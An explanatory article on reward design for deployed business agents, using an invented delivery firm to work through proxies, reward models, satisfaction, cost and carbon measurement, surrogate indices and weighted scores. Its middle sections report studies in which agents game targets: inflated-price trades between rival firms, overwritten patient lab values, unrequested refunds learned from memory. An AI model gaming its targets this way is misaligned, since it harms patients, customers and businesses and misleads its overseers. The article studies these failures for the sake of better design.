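# Reward Design and Safe Learning Loops for Deployed AI Agents

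## What is a reward, and how does a deployed agent learn from one?

Reward design means choosing the number that an AI system learns to increase. Many companies now run operational agents, which are AI systems that take actions in a running business, such as issuing refunds, scheduling deliveries or changing prices. Such an agent usually combines a large language model, which produces text, with tools that let it read records and trigger payments or orders. Companies adjust these agents using scores from live operation, such as customer ratings, cost per case and energy used. This makes the agent better at whatever the score measures, which may not be the job the company intended.

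### The spoiled order

An invented delivery firm supplies the worked figures. A customer writes to the firm's support agent that an order arrived spoiled. The agent can apologise, send a voucher or have the order delivered again. From past cases the firm knows the average result of each action:

| Action | Satisfaction (0 to 1) | Cost per case | Carbon per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.40 | 1 euro | 0.1 kg |
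| Voucher | 0.70 | 6 euros | 0.1 kg |
| Re-delivery | 0.90 | 9 euros | 2.1 kg |

Re-delivery pleases customers most, but it costs nine times as much as an apology and produces 21 times as much carbon. The voucher is not the sole best option on any measure (it ties with the apology on carbon), but many managers would pick it.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing among the actions. In a language model, this rule is implicit in the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training), the instructions it receives and any stored memory it reads. Suppose the agent currently apologises in 50% of cases, sends a voucher in 30% and re-delivers in 20%. Average satisfaction is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.59, and the average case costs 4.10 euros and emits 0.50 kg of carbon.

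A reward is a number attached to an action or to a whole case, higher for better. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects the rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more. A very simple version keeps one adjustable number θ per action and converts these numbers into probabilities, so that a higher θ makes an action more frequent:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / sum of exp(θ) over all actions

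Each update then changes θ(a) by

step size × π(a) × (reward of a − average reward)

Each update makes actions that do better than average more likely and the others less likely. With satisfaction as the reward and a step size of 1, θ falls by 0.095 for the apology and rises by 0.033 for the voucher and 0.062 for re-delivery. After this one update, the agent apologises in 46.5% of cases, sends a voucher in 31.7% and re-delivers in 21.8%. Average satisfaction rises to 0.604, but cost also rises to 4.33 euros and carbon to 0.54 kg, because neither is part of the reward. Repeated updates continue this shift until the agent re-delivers nearly every spoiled order. If the firm rewarded only low cost, the same procedure would end with every customer getting an apology.

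The procedure also requires the agent to try different actions. If the agent had never re-delivered an order, the firm would have no record of the 0.90, and no update could favour an action without a record. Reinforcement learning therefore has to use some cases for exploration, which means some customers get the worse option.

Real support cases run over several steps, which the general theory handles with a state (what the agent can observe), an action, a reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Values of γ below 1 make later rewards count for less. The aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward is typically zero until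 the response ends and then a single score, and developers commonly set γ to 1. A single score at the end doesn't identify which earlier choices earned it, so a good rating after a long conversation may reflect the voucher, the polite wording or the speed of the first reply.

Many methods for training on human feedback drop the sequence and treat each prompt as a separate case with one response and one reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The spoiled order example has this simpler form.

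### Proxies and reward models

The firm cannot observe customer satisfaction directly. It sees a star rating, a complaint or a second message about the same order. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the firm wants. Nearly every reward in business is based on proxies, and an agent that optimizes a proxy hard enough can leave the real outcome unchanged or make it worse.

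Yang and colleagues distinguish three sources of reward for language models. A rule can compute the reward, for example 1 if the replacement arrived within a day and 0 if not. A second language model can act as a judge and grade the conversation. Or developers can train a reward model to predict a rating or reaction, and use its prediction as the reward. The delivery firm would want a reward model if many customers never answered its survey, because the model would give every case a score.

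Reward models often learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. In the standard formula, which Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that they prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score from the reward model. A lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. Training then raises the predicted score in place of the human judgment. Since the prediction is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference version of the model. Without the penalty the policy may drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's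 errors.

### Three ways a score acts on an agent

"Learning from feedback" covers several different processes in a deployed agent, and the differences matter for anyone who has to control it.

A score can change the model's weights. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether users accept or reject the suggestions. That model handles over 400 million requests a day. The company uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. In live A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error. Such training can produce behaviour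 that nobody at the company wrote or examined beforehand.

Developers can also use a score to select among prompts, memories or versions of an agent without changing its weights. The delivery firm might write two sets of instructions, one telling the agent to offer a voucher at once and one telling it to ask first what the customer would like, and keep whichever scores higher. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which developers revised modular prompts using simulated and live tests. It reports satisfaction gains in five deployed support agents, in areas from logistics to debt management, and leaves using these evaluations to train weights for future work. Selection seems safer than training because people can read the candidates, but this advantage shrinks when software generates hundreds of them and keeps the one with the highest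 score.

An agent's memory can select which actions it repeats, without a manager's involvement. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of earlier actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. Across 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the historically successful action in more than 60% of cases, even though it worked against the user or the business. In one of the paper's examples, a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback, and the agent starts offering refunds that customers have not requested. The researchers wrote the memories for the test, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often this happens in live systems. The result does show that past scores can change an agent's behavior without changing its weights.

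A manager can also write the score into the instructions as a target, such as "Keep average satisfaction above 0.80." The model reads the target and acts on it in the next case, without any update.

Two sets of simulated tests indicate how strong this effect can be. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run six firms in a coffee supply chain. When the instructions asked only for the highest net income, no evaluated agent traded with or messaged its direct rival. The researchers then gave two rival roasters a revenue target of 20,000 dollars in 30 days, threatened to replace whoever missed it and told them no other measure mattered. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold coffee back and forth at inflated prices in all three runs, in one run at about 60 times the market price. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival firm, it refused such a trade,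 and none took place. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or banned fraud also stopped the inflated trades. There were only three runs per setting, and because the new instructions changed several things at once, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the target from that of the threat.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested more models on a wider range of work. They built 40 scenarios in which an honest agent would miss its performance target. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients a day and the database holds 30; one model overwrote the laboratory values of 25 patients. Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Each scenario came in two wordings, one that demanded the result and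 one that only mentioned what a good result would bring. The softer wording lowered Grok 4.20's rate from 69.2% to 56.4% but made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro (42.5% against 45.0%). The researchers built the conflict into every scenario, and they warn against reading the rates as frequencies in real deployments. Still, a firm's scores can cause trouble even if it doesn't train its agents on live data.

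Few teams appear to train weights on live scores in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen used the provider's models unchanged, five trained on example answers at least some of the time, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the accompanying survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, some with a language model's help, and 9% used automatic prompt optimisers. Teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. The sample leans towards American teams and the researchers' own contacts, and the data date from April to November 2025, so the shares may well have changed since.

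### The learning loop

When a company uses scores to change an agent's weights or choose between versions, it repeats six stages: act, log, score, update, check and release. At the delivery firm, for example, the agent sends a customer a voucher. The system logs her message, the order record, the action and the version of the agent that took it. The next day she rates the case, and the firm converts her rating to a number between 0 and 1. After a few thousand cases, the firm updates the agent by training it or choosing a different prompt. It checks the new version against the old one and releases it if the results are good enough. The new version then produces the records for the next round.

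The speed of this cycle depends largely on how soon a score arrives. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's users usually react within an hour, which makes the five-hour cycle possible. For agents that prepare insurance approvals, Pan and colleagues found that feedback comes late, through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals. The delivery firm gets a rating in a day but needs months to learn whether the customer orders again.

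Companies also differ in how much of the update they automate. Composer's weights change through a pipeline that converts user reactions into rewards, with standard tests before each release. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) sends live records to queues for human review and to collections of past cases on which developers can replay a new version. The records never change prompts or rules directly. In one instance, developers found from the logs that the component that ranks retrieved documents was the weak point, so they retrained it instead of buying a larger language model. This kind of loop is slower, but people can trace and undo each change.

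*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares three ways to check a new version of a customer-service agent before release: handwritten test cases, an A/B test with real customers, and conversations with simulated customers. The A/B test measures the real outcome but exposes customers to any faults in the new version. Simulation avoids that risk but is only as good as its imitation of customers. In the paper's system, scores from simulated and real conversations correlated highly, though across only four deployed versions. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

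### Kerr's claims department

Companies had trouble with rewards long before they had AI agents. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes the department that paid surgical claims at a large American insurance company. The company wanted accurate payments, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint from policyholders. Underpaid customers complained loudly, but those who received too much often kept quiet.

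The doctor's statement often didn't make clear which of two operations the patient had had, and the two had different benefits. Writing to ask would have lowered another measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New employees in several sections soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The annual pay rise gave them little reason to do otherwise. Outstanding workers received 5%, but at most two people per section could get that rating. Nearly everyone else received 4%, and those guilty of gross negligence received 3%. A worker who was absent or late three times within six months lost the entire 4 or 5%. Kerr's interpretation is that the company hoped for performance but paid for attendance. He offers the case as an illustration and gives no figure for the overpayments.

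In reinforcement learning terms, the complaint count was a proxy for accuracy, and "pay it out" was the policy employees settled on under it. The count registered errors in only one direction. The delivery firm's ratings have the same gap, because a customer who would have been content with a voucher has no reason to complain about a second delivery.

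## How are customer satisfaction, cost and sustainability measured?

The averages in the spoiled order example depend on which records the firm decided to count, how long it chose to wait for them and how it chose to handle cases that left no record. Those decisions determine what the agent later learns to increase.

### Signals of satisfaction

A support operation can log at least six signs that a customer was satisfied or not.

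| Signal | Usual delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey rating | Hours to days | Customers who do not answer |
| Thumbs up or down | Seconds | Anything that happens after the reply |
| Unhappy follow-up message | Minutes to hours | Customers who give up quietly |
| Repeat contact | Days | Customers who leave, or who return through a channel the firm does not match |
| Retention | Months | Which case, if any, made the customer stay |
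| Score from a judge model | Seconds | Anything outside the records the judge receives |

Surveys are the most direct way to measure customer satisfaction, but not everyone answers, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Ratings also reflect things the agent doesn't control. For example, a customer who receives a polite, correct refusal may give one star because she dislikes the refund rule. If the firm trains the agent on that rating, the agent learns to avoid refusals.

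Thumbs and emoji reactions, such as the Love reaction that Meta has used as a training signal, arrive almost at once, so they can come before the customer knows whether the problem was solved. For example, a customer who reads "your replacement comes tomorrow" can press thumbs up even if the replacement then fails to arrive.

Follow-up messages and repeat contacts can be measured even when users don't leave ratings. Cursor gets these signals quickly, but a customer with a spoiled order may not get in touch again until days later, and then by telephone. The firm then has to match the call to the earlier chat and choose a time window. A two-day window gives a quick score but misses a customer who calls on the fifth day. A longer window includes that customer, but also includes people who are writing about something else.

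Unlike a survey, a judge model can grade every conversation by the same instructions. But if it receives only the transcript, it will give "I have issued your refund" the same grade whether or not the payment went through. Giving the judge the payment record fixes that error, though it still cannot observe how the customer felt.

Retention, meaning whether the customer keeps buying, is closest to what most companies want, but it is very slow to measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the change can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users. Typical experiments run from three days to three months. A support case is also a small part of a customer's year, so price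 changes and competitors can easily hide its effect on retention.

### What "resolved" means

Many support teams report a resolution rate instead of choosing among these signals. This rate depends on how the firm counts customers who stop replying, so it may not show how many problems were solved.

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin and charges $0.99 per "outcome". Fin's pricing page defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer writes something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours without a reply is enough. According to the page, Intercom also counts a resolution and bills for it when a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves.

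Intercom removes the charge for a resolved conversation if the customer later returns to it for more help. It doesn't bill when the agent's last message was a clarifying question, or when the agent detects frustration and passes the case to a person under its default rules. But it does bill for a handover to a person when the business has configured a procedure to end that way. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom also marks a conversation as resolved and charges for it when a customer asks for a person, a setting makes the agent collect information first, and the customer stops replying.

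Outsiders can easily misread the label. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a marketing page by Intercom's payments partner, describes a fee that applies only when the customer confirms that the answer worked, but the current terms allow charges in more cases.

There is a reasonable case for counting silence as a resolution, since many satisfied people never write back. Suppose the delivery firm has 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer leaves after the answer, and in 300 the customer asks for a person. Counting only confirmations gives a resolution rate of 30%, which is surely too low. Counting silence as well gives 70%. If the firm then finds that 100 of the silent customers telephoned within a week, the rate falls to 60%, but the firm is still guessing that the other 300 got the help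 they needed.

An imperfect rule may be good enough for billing if both parties know it in advance. It is riskier as a reward, because an agent could raise the 70% by making further contact harder. A firm that wants to use the label for learning would do better to store confirmations, silences and returns as separate fields.

### Cost, and who pays it

Cost seems easier because it is already in euros. The invented totals of 1, 6 and 9 euros per case break down like this, if a handover to a person costs 10 euros and a repeat contact 2 euros:

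| Average cost per case, in euros | Apology | Voucher | Re-delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, or goods and driver | 0.00 | 5.50 | 8.60 |
| Model and tool use | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Handovers to a person | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Repeat contacts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

The firm learns these costs at different times. It knows its model use within seconds and its staff hours after the shift. A voucher costs nothing until the customer redeems it, which may take months, so the firm has to estimate that cost. It also has to wait to see whether the customer contacts it again. If the firm scored cases on model use and staff hours alone, an apology would appear to cost 10 cents, and re-delivery would look 87 times as expensive instead of nine times.

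The total should also include failed work. Amazon's cloud guidance *AGENTSUS02-BP04 Measure and optimize the environmental footprint of agent workloads* recommends tracking tokens per successful completion and the share of runs that fail or that users abandon. If each attempt costs 10 cents and one in five fails, a completed case costs 12.5 cents. Cost per attempt would leave out the extra 2.5 cents, so an agent that failed quickly would look cheap.

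Even a complete list of the firm's costs leaves out the time its customers lose. Under the agent's current mix of actions, 43 of every 1,000 cases are handed over to a person. Suppose the firm cuts staff so that a handover costs 7 euros instead of 10, and each of these customers waits 30 minutes longer. The firm saves 129 euros per 1,000 cases, but the customers lose 21.5 hours, worth 258 euros if an hour of their time is worth 12 euros. Together, the firm and its customers are 129 euros worse off. Long forms and repeated requests for the same photograph also shift work to customers without appearing in the firm's accounts. To measure these losses, the firm has to log waiting time and the number of steps it asks of the customer.

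Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into rewording their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that treated more searches as a good sign could have mistaken the extra work for success.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, concluded that it had given cost too much weight in customer support. In 2024 it claimed that its chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 human agents. Ivanova (2025), in the Fortune article *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski later called cost "a too predominant evaluation factor" and said the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

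The change was smaller than many headlines implied. Ivanova notes that the new scheme had two agents at that point, and a spokesperson said the company was still "AI-first". heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that Klarna's customers had never depended on AI alone, because the company still had several thousand human service agents. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski still expects the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000, largely because of AI. Klarna's admission is useful evidence that managers can put cost ahead of quality when they evaluate an AI agent. It doesn't show how much quality fell, since Siemiatkowski gave no figure, or whether human agents would have done better on the same cases.

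### Emissions

Firms almost always estimate the carbon from a support case rather than measure it directly. They multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of that activity. If a second delivery adds 8 km of driving and the van emits 250 g per km, the re-delivery adds 2 kg. The other 0.1 kg in the example is the firm's allowance for offices and equipment, which it adds to every case.

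For electricity, the factor is called carbon intensity and is measured in grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh). It has two common versions. Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by the total electricity it produces. Marginal intensity is the emissions per kWh from the power plant that would supply one more unit of demand.

Suppose the firm has a 10 kWh computing job, such as overnight route planning, and an agent chooses when to run it. Hour A has an average intensity of 200 g per kWh and a marginal intensity of 700 g, which can happen when wind supplies much of the grid's power but a coal plant would meet any extra demand. Hour B has an average intensity of 350 g and a marginal intensity of 400 g. By the average, the job emits 2 kg in hour A and 3.5 kg in hour B, but by the marginal figure it emits 7 kg in A and 4 kg in B. An agent with the average in its reward would learn to pick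 hour A, which, if the marginal estimates are right, would add 3 kg of emissions each time compared with hour B.

Marginal intensity measures how emissions would change if a job moved, which is what the agent needs to know. *CATS* (2026), which presents a simulator for scheduling data-centre work, uses marginal intensity throughout and cites comparisons in which average rates misled schedulers.

Marginal carbon intensity is hard to know because power companies decide separately which plants to turn up, mostly in response to prices, and their choices also depend on weather and demand in neighbouring regions. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) judged marginal data too uncertain for practical use for this reason. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025), which used both average and marginal intensity, compared two January 2023 days one week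 apart. Average intensity followed a similar pattern on both days, while marginal intensity varied a great deal. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) goes further and rejects marginal intensity both for carbon accounting and for making demand flexible.

While the dispute is unsettled, a firm can use average intensity for its annual total, because the shares assigned to all users add up to the grid's total emissions. For decisions about timing, it can calculate emissions with both factors and be wary of rewarding any shift that lowers them under only one. AWS recommends moving work that can wait to off-peak hours, partly because it says the grid is cleaner then. Hours A and B show that whether it is cleaner depends on the place, the hour and the factor.

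#### Energy per query

The agent's own computing accounts for little of the emissions in the delivery example. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's own figures for the median text prompt in its Gemini app, which used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025 and emitted 0.03 g of CO₂ equivalent. Twenty such prompts would emit 0.6 g, compared with 2,000 g for the second delivery. A long agent task may use much more energy than a chat prompt, but the firm should still measure its vans' emissions first.

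The 0.24 Wh figure depends on what Google counted. The chips that run the model account for 0.14 Wh. The host computers' processors and memory add 0.06 Wh, machines kept ready for spikes in demand add 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead add 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, would give 0.10 Wh. Both figures exclude training, users' devices and the external network. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put an average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he gave no method, so nobody can tell whether his figure is comparable to Google's.

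The carbon figure also depends on how Google counts the clean energy it buys. In 2024 the grids that supplied its data centres emitted 345 g per kWh. Google subtracts 251 g for its clean energy purchases and uses the remaining 94 g in the calculation. Without that credit, electricity emissions per prompt would be about 3.7 times as high. Google also applies the previous year's average emissions factor, which is fine for a report but can't help an agent choose between two hours of the same night.

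Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts underestimates a firm's total energy use, because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest and raises the mean above the median.

#### Per case or in total

Emissions per case can fall while total emissions rise. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* reports the same improvement alongside a 37% rise in Google's total electricity use in 2025. AGI's *IA, la sfida del futuro si gioca su energia e acqua* (2026), an Italian news agency's account of Google's environmental report, adds that operational emissions fell by 2%. The total that Google uses for its climate target, which includes most of its supply chain, rose by 18% to about 14.5 million tonnes. Most of that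 increase came from hardware production and construction, which per-prompt energy measurements would not include.

The delivery firm could see the same pattern on a small scale. It now emits 0.50 kg per case over 10,000 cases a month, or 5,000 kg in total. If a new agent lowers emissions per case to 0.40 kg but makes complaining so easy that cases rise to 14,000, the total becomes 5,600 kg. Under a per-case reward, this would count as a 20% improvement. If the reward were instead for low total emissions, the agent would benefit from discouraging complaints from customers with genuine problems.

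### Predicting a slow outcome from early signals

The delivery firm cares whether a customer still orders in six months, but it has to choose between two versions of its agent this week. A surrogate index is a prediction of the slow outcome from several early signals. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define it as

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the slow outcome, S is the early signals, and X is what the firm knew about the customer beforehand. The expression is the average outcome among customers with those signals and that background.

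The firm first needs old records that contain both the early signals and the later orders. Suppose a linear model fitted to them predicts that the chance of another order within six months is

0.30 + 0.40 × rating − 0.20 × repeat contact

where the repeat contact is 1 if the customer wrote again and 0 if not. The firm then assigns customers at random to the old or the new agent. The new one raises the average rating by 0.05 but also raises the share of repeat contacts by 0.02. The predicted effect is 0.40 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.016, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The old data set the importance of each signal, so managers don't have to argue about it.

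This works under three assumptions. First, assignment to the two versions must be as good as random once the firm accounts for X, and this is the only assumption the firm controls. Second, the new agent must affect later orders only through the early signals in the index. Third, the relation between signals and orders must be the same in the old records as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of results from four sites of a California job-training programme. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. Employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the nine-year effect closely. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with direct measurement.

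Evidence from online services is also fairly good. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 A/B tests at Netflix to compare an index built from 14 days of data with direct results at 63 days. The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed with those. The index identified 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching, and none of the changes it selected proved significantly harmful at 63 days. However, two months is still a short period for a firm that cares about next year's orders.

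An index also seems to be a better target than early revenue alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), effects estimated with the index after the first month were indistinguishable from effects on actual 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

The prediction can fail because the old records show only a correlation between ratings and repeat orders. Loyal customers may give high ratings and also reorder for reasons unrelated to support. If a higher rating raises the chance of another order by only 0.05, instead of 0.40, the effect in the example becomes 0.05 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.02 = −0.0015, so orders fall slightly even though ratings rise. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this reversal, called the surrogate paradox,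 for services where short-term engagement rises while long-term retention declines.

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought such reversals were rare, but saw more of them in changes to content quality, in pricing and in games that push purchases hard. At Facebook, a group of users whose feeds had fewer filters against clickbait and similar material was more active than other users by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. Generous vouchers or pressure to close cases might work the same way for a support agent, though the workshop did not examine support.

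Optimising the signals can also break their link with the outcome. One participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending users a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as well. This matters more for a learning agent than for a one-off test, because the agent repeatedly searches for whatever raises the index.

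Confidence intervals don't reveal these failures, because they are calculated as if the index were valid. The workshop's participants agreed that a company can check an index only by running long experiments, and that an index learned from one kind of change may give wrong predictions for another. The delivery firm could keep a few hundred customers on the old agent for six months and compare their actual orders with the prediction. The firm would need to test the index again if it later let the agent grant refunds as well as vouchers.

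## What happens when the objectives are added into one score?

For each response to a spoiled order, the delivery firm now has three measurements: satisfaction, cost and carbon. Its agent learns from a single number, so the firm has to combine them. The most common method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results:

r = S − a × cost − b × carbon

S is satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, cost is in euros and carbon is in kilograms. The weights a and b convert euros and kilograms into points of satisfaction. If a is 0.05, the firm treats one euro as worth 0.05 points, so raising a customer's satisfaction from 0 to 1 is worth 20 euros. If b is 0.05, avoiding a kilogram of carbon is also worth 0.05 points.

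With b fixed at 0.05, the best action depends on a:

| Weight on cost (a) | Apology | Voucher | Re-delivery | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.365 | 0.515 | 0.525 | Re-delivery |
| 0.05 | 0.345 | 0.395 | 0.345 | Voucher |
| 0.07 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.165 | Apology |

The voucher scores highest for any a between 0.033 and 0.06. At 0.03 it scores only 0.01 below re-delivery, so if the firm's surveys overstated satisfaction with re-delivery by 0.02, the voucher would actually be the better choice. A learning agent would still end up re-delivering almost every order, however small the difference in scores.

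The two weights also imply a price for carbon. When a and b are both 0.05, a kilogram of carbon reduces the agent's reward as much as one euro of cost does, which implies a price of 1,000 euros per tonne. If b stays at 0.05, the price is 1,667 euros per tonne at a = 0.03 and 714 at a = 0.07. A manager who raises a to save money therefore also lowers the implied carbon price, probably without meaning to.

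### When no weight selects the voucher

Suppose the firm stops counting carbon and sets b to 0. Re-delivery is then the best action when a is below 0.0625, and the apology is best when a is above it. The voucher is never best, whatever the value of a, even though neither of the other actions beats it on both satisfaction and cost. An apology leaves customers less satisfied than the voucher does, and re-delivery costs more.

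Going from an apology to a voucher costs 5 euros more and adds 0.30 points of satisfaction, or 0.060 per euro. Going from a voucher to re-delivery costs another 3 euros and adds 0.20 points, or 0.067 per euro. The second step adds more satisfaction per euro, so a firm willing to pay for the first should pay for the second too.

All three actions lie on the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one objective means losing on another. But if the firm plots satisfaction against cost and draws a straight line from the apology to re-delivery, the voucher sits slightly below it. Points on the line represent mixtures of those two actions. Re-delivering in 62.5% of cases and apologising in the rest gives an average satisfaction of 0.7125 at 6 euros per case, while the voucher gives 0.70 at the same cost. A weighted sum can only select options on the outer edge of such a plot, so it misses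 any option inside that edge, such as the voucher.

Skipping the voucher is correct by the firm's own score. But the mixture treats identical customers differently. Of eight people with the same spoiled order, five get a re-delivery and three get an apology. A firm that objects to this cares about something its score leaves out. Learning wouldn't settle on the mixture anyway, because the updates push the agent towards one extreme or the other unless a is exactly 0.0625. A small change in a could switch nearly every customer from re-delivery to an apology.

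Adding carbon to the score can lead to the voucher being selected again, because the mixture emits 1.35 kg per case and the voucher only 0.1 kg. This happens only if the firm values carbon at more than about 167 euros per tonne. At any lower price, the voucher is not selected at any value of a.

### Scales and overlaps

The effect of a weight depends on the unit of the quantity it multiplies. If a programmer starts logging cost in cents but leaves a at 0.05, the penalty for a voucher rises from 0.30 to 30, and the agent learns to give everyone an apology instead of a voucher.

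Researchers who train heating and cooling controllers have the same difficulty with energy use, which varies with the building and its equipment. They often tune the weights by hand for each building, according to *Building2Building* (2026), which provides a large set of simulated buildings for this training. Its own score divides each term by a constant that depends on the building type and how well a simple controller performs there.

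Software can find some of these errors. In *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model adjusted reward weights after reading summaries of training results from a simulated task. When the researchers set the weight on energy 500 times too large, GPT-4o needed an average of 5.2 rounds of adjustment to meet the users' requirements, and the smaller GPT-4o mini needed 8.6. These averages come from five attempts each. People also have to state the requirements as numbers, such as zero violations of a limit.

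Objectives can also overlap. The firm's cost per case already includes 2 euros for each repeat contact. Suppose a manager adds a penalty of 0.6 for every repeat contact. Repeat contacts follow 15% of apologies and 5% of vouchers, so at a = 0.07 the apology's score falls from 0.325 to 0.235 and the voucher's from 0.275 to 0.245, making the voucher the best action. The manager may have good reasons for the penalty, because a second contact also takes up the customer's time, but then it should reflect that time and not count the 2 euros again.

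Cost and carbon overlap whenever both depend on energy use. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a controller for a simulated office building with weights of 0.2 on comfort, 0.4 on energy cost and 0.4 on carbon. Compared with a fixed schedule, it cut cost by 9.9% and carbon by 10.5%. Because the two fell by nearly the same percentage, the score in effect put a weight of about 0.8 on saving energy. Li and Zhang don't discuss this as double counting. Cost and carbon can also diverge when electricity is cheap but carbon-intensive.

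The weights hardly mattered in this building. In a mild Californian summer, even the lowest settings kept every occupied room comfortable, so there was no trade-off between comfort and cost. Shifting still more weight from comfort to cost therefore left the daily bill almost unchanged.

Some overlap between rewards is deliberate. For programming tasks, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing all tests. Each step requires the one before it. A program that runs but fails a test still earns 0.35 for the first three steps, which gives the model something to learn from before it can solve the whole problem.

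### Normalising the score

Training software often rescales rewards, which can change the effect of each objective's weight. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, the model answers the same prompt several times. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

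With several objectives, developers usually add the rewards first and then normalise the sum. Hu and colleagues show that this preserves the relative weights within a group, because it divides every part of the sum by the same number. However, it changes the size of the update. Suppose the agent tries two responses to one case, at a = 0.03 and b = 0.05. If it tries a voucher and a re-delivery, the rewards are 0.515 and 0.525. If it tries an apology and a voucher, they are 0.365 and 0.515. Normalising turns both pairs into −0.71 and +0.71, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 0.15. Across many cases, an objective that often makes a small difference can therefore gain influence relative to one that occasionally makes a large difference.

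Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that adding the objectives into one score loses information. An answer that meets two requirements should produce a stronger signal than an answer that meets one, but GRPO gives both the same value when it compares each with an answer that meets neither. Their method normalises each objective separately, then adds the results using the chosen weights.

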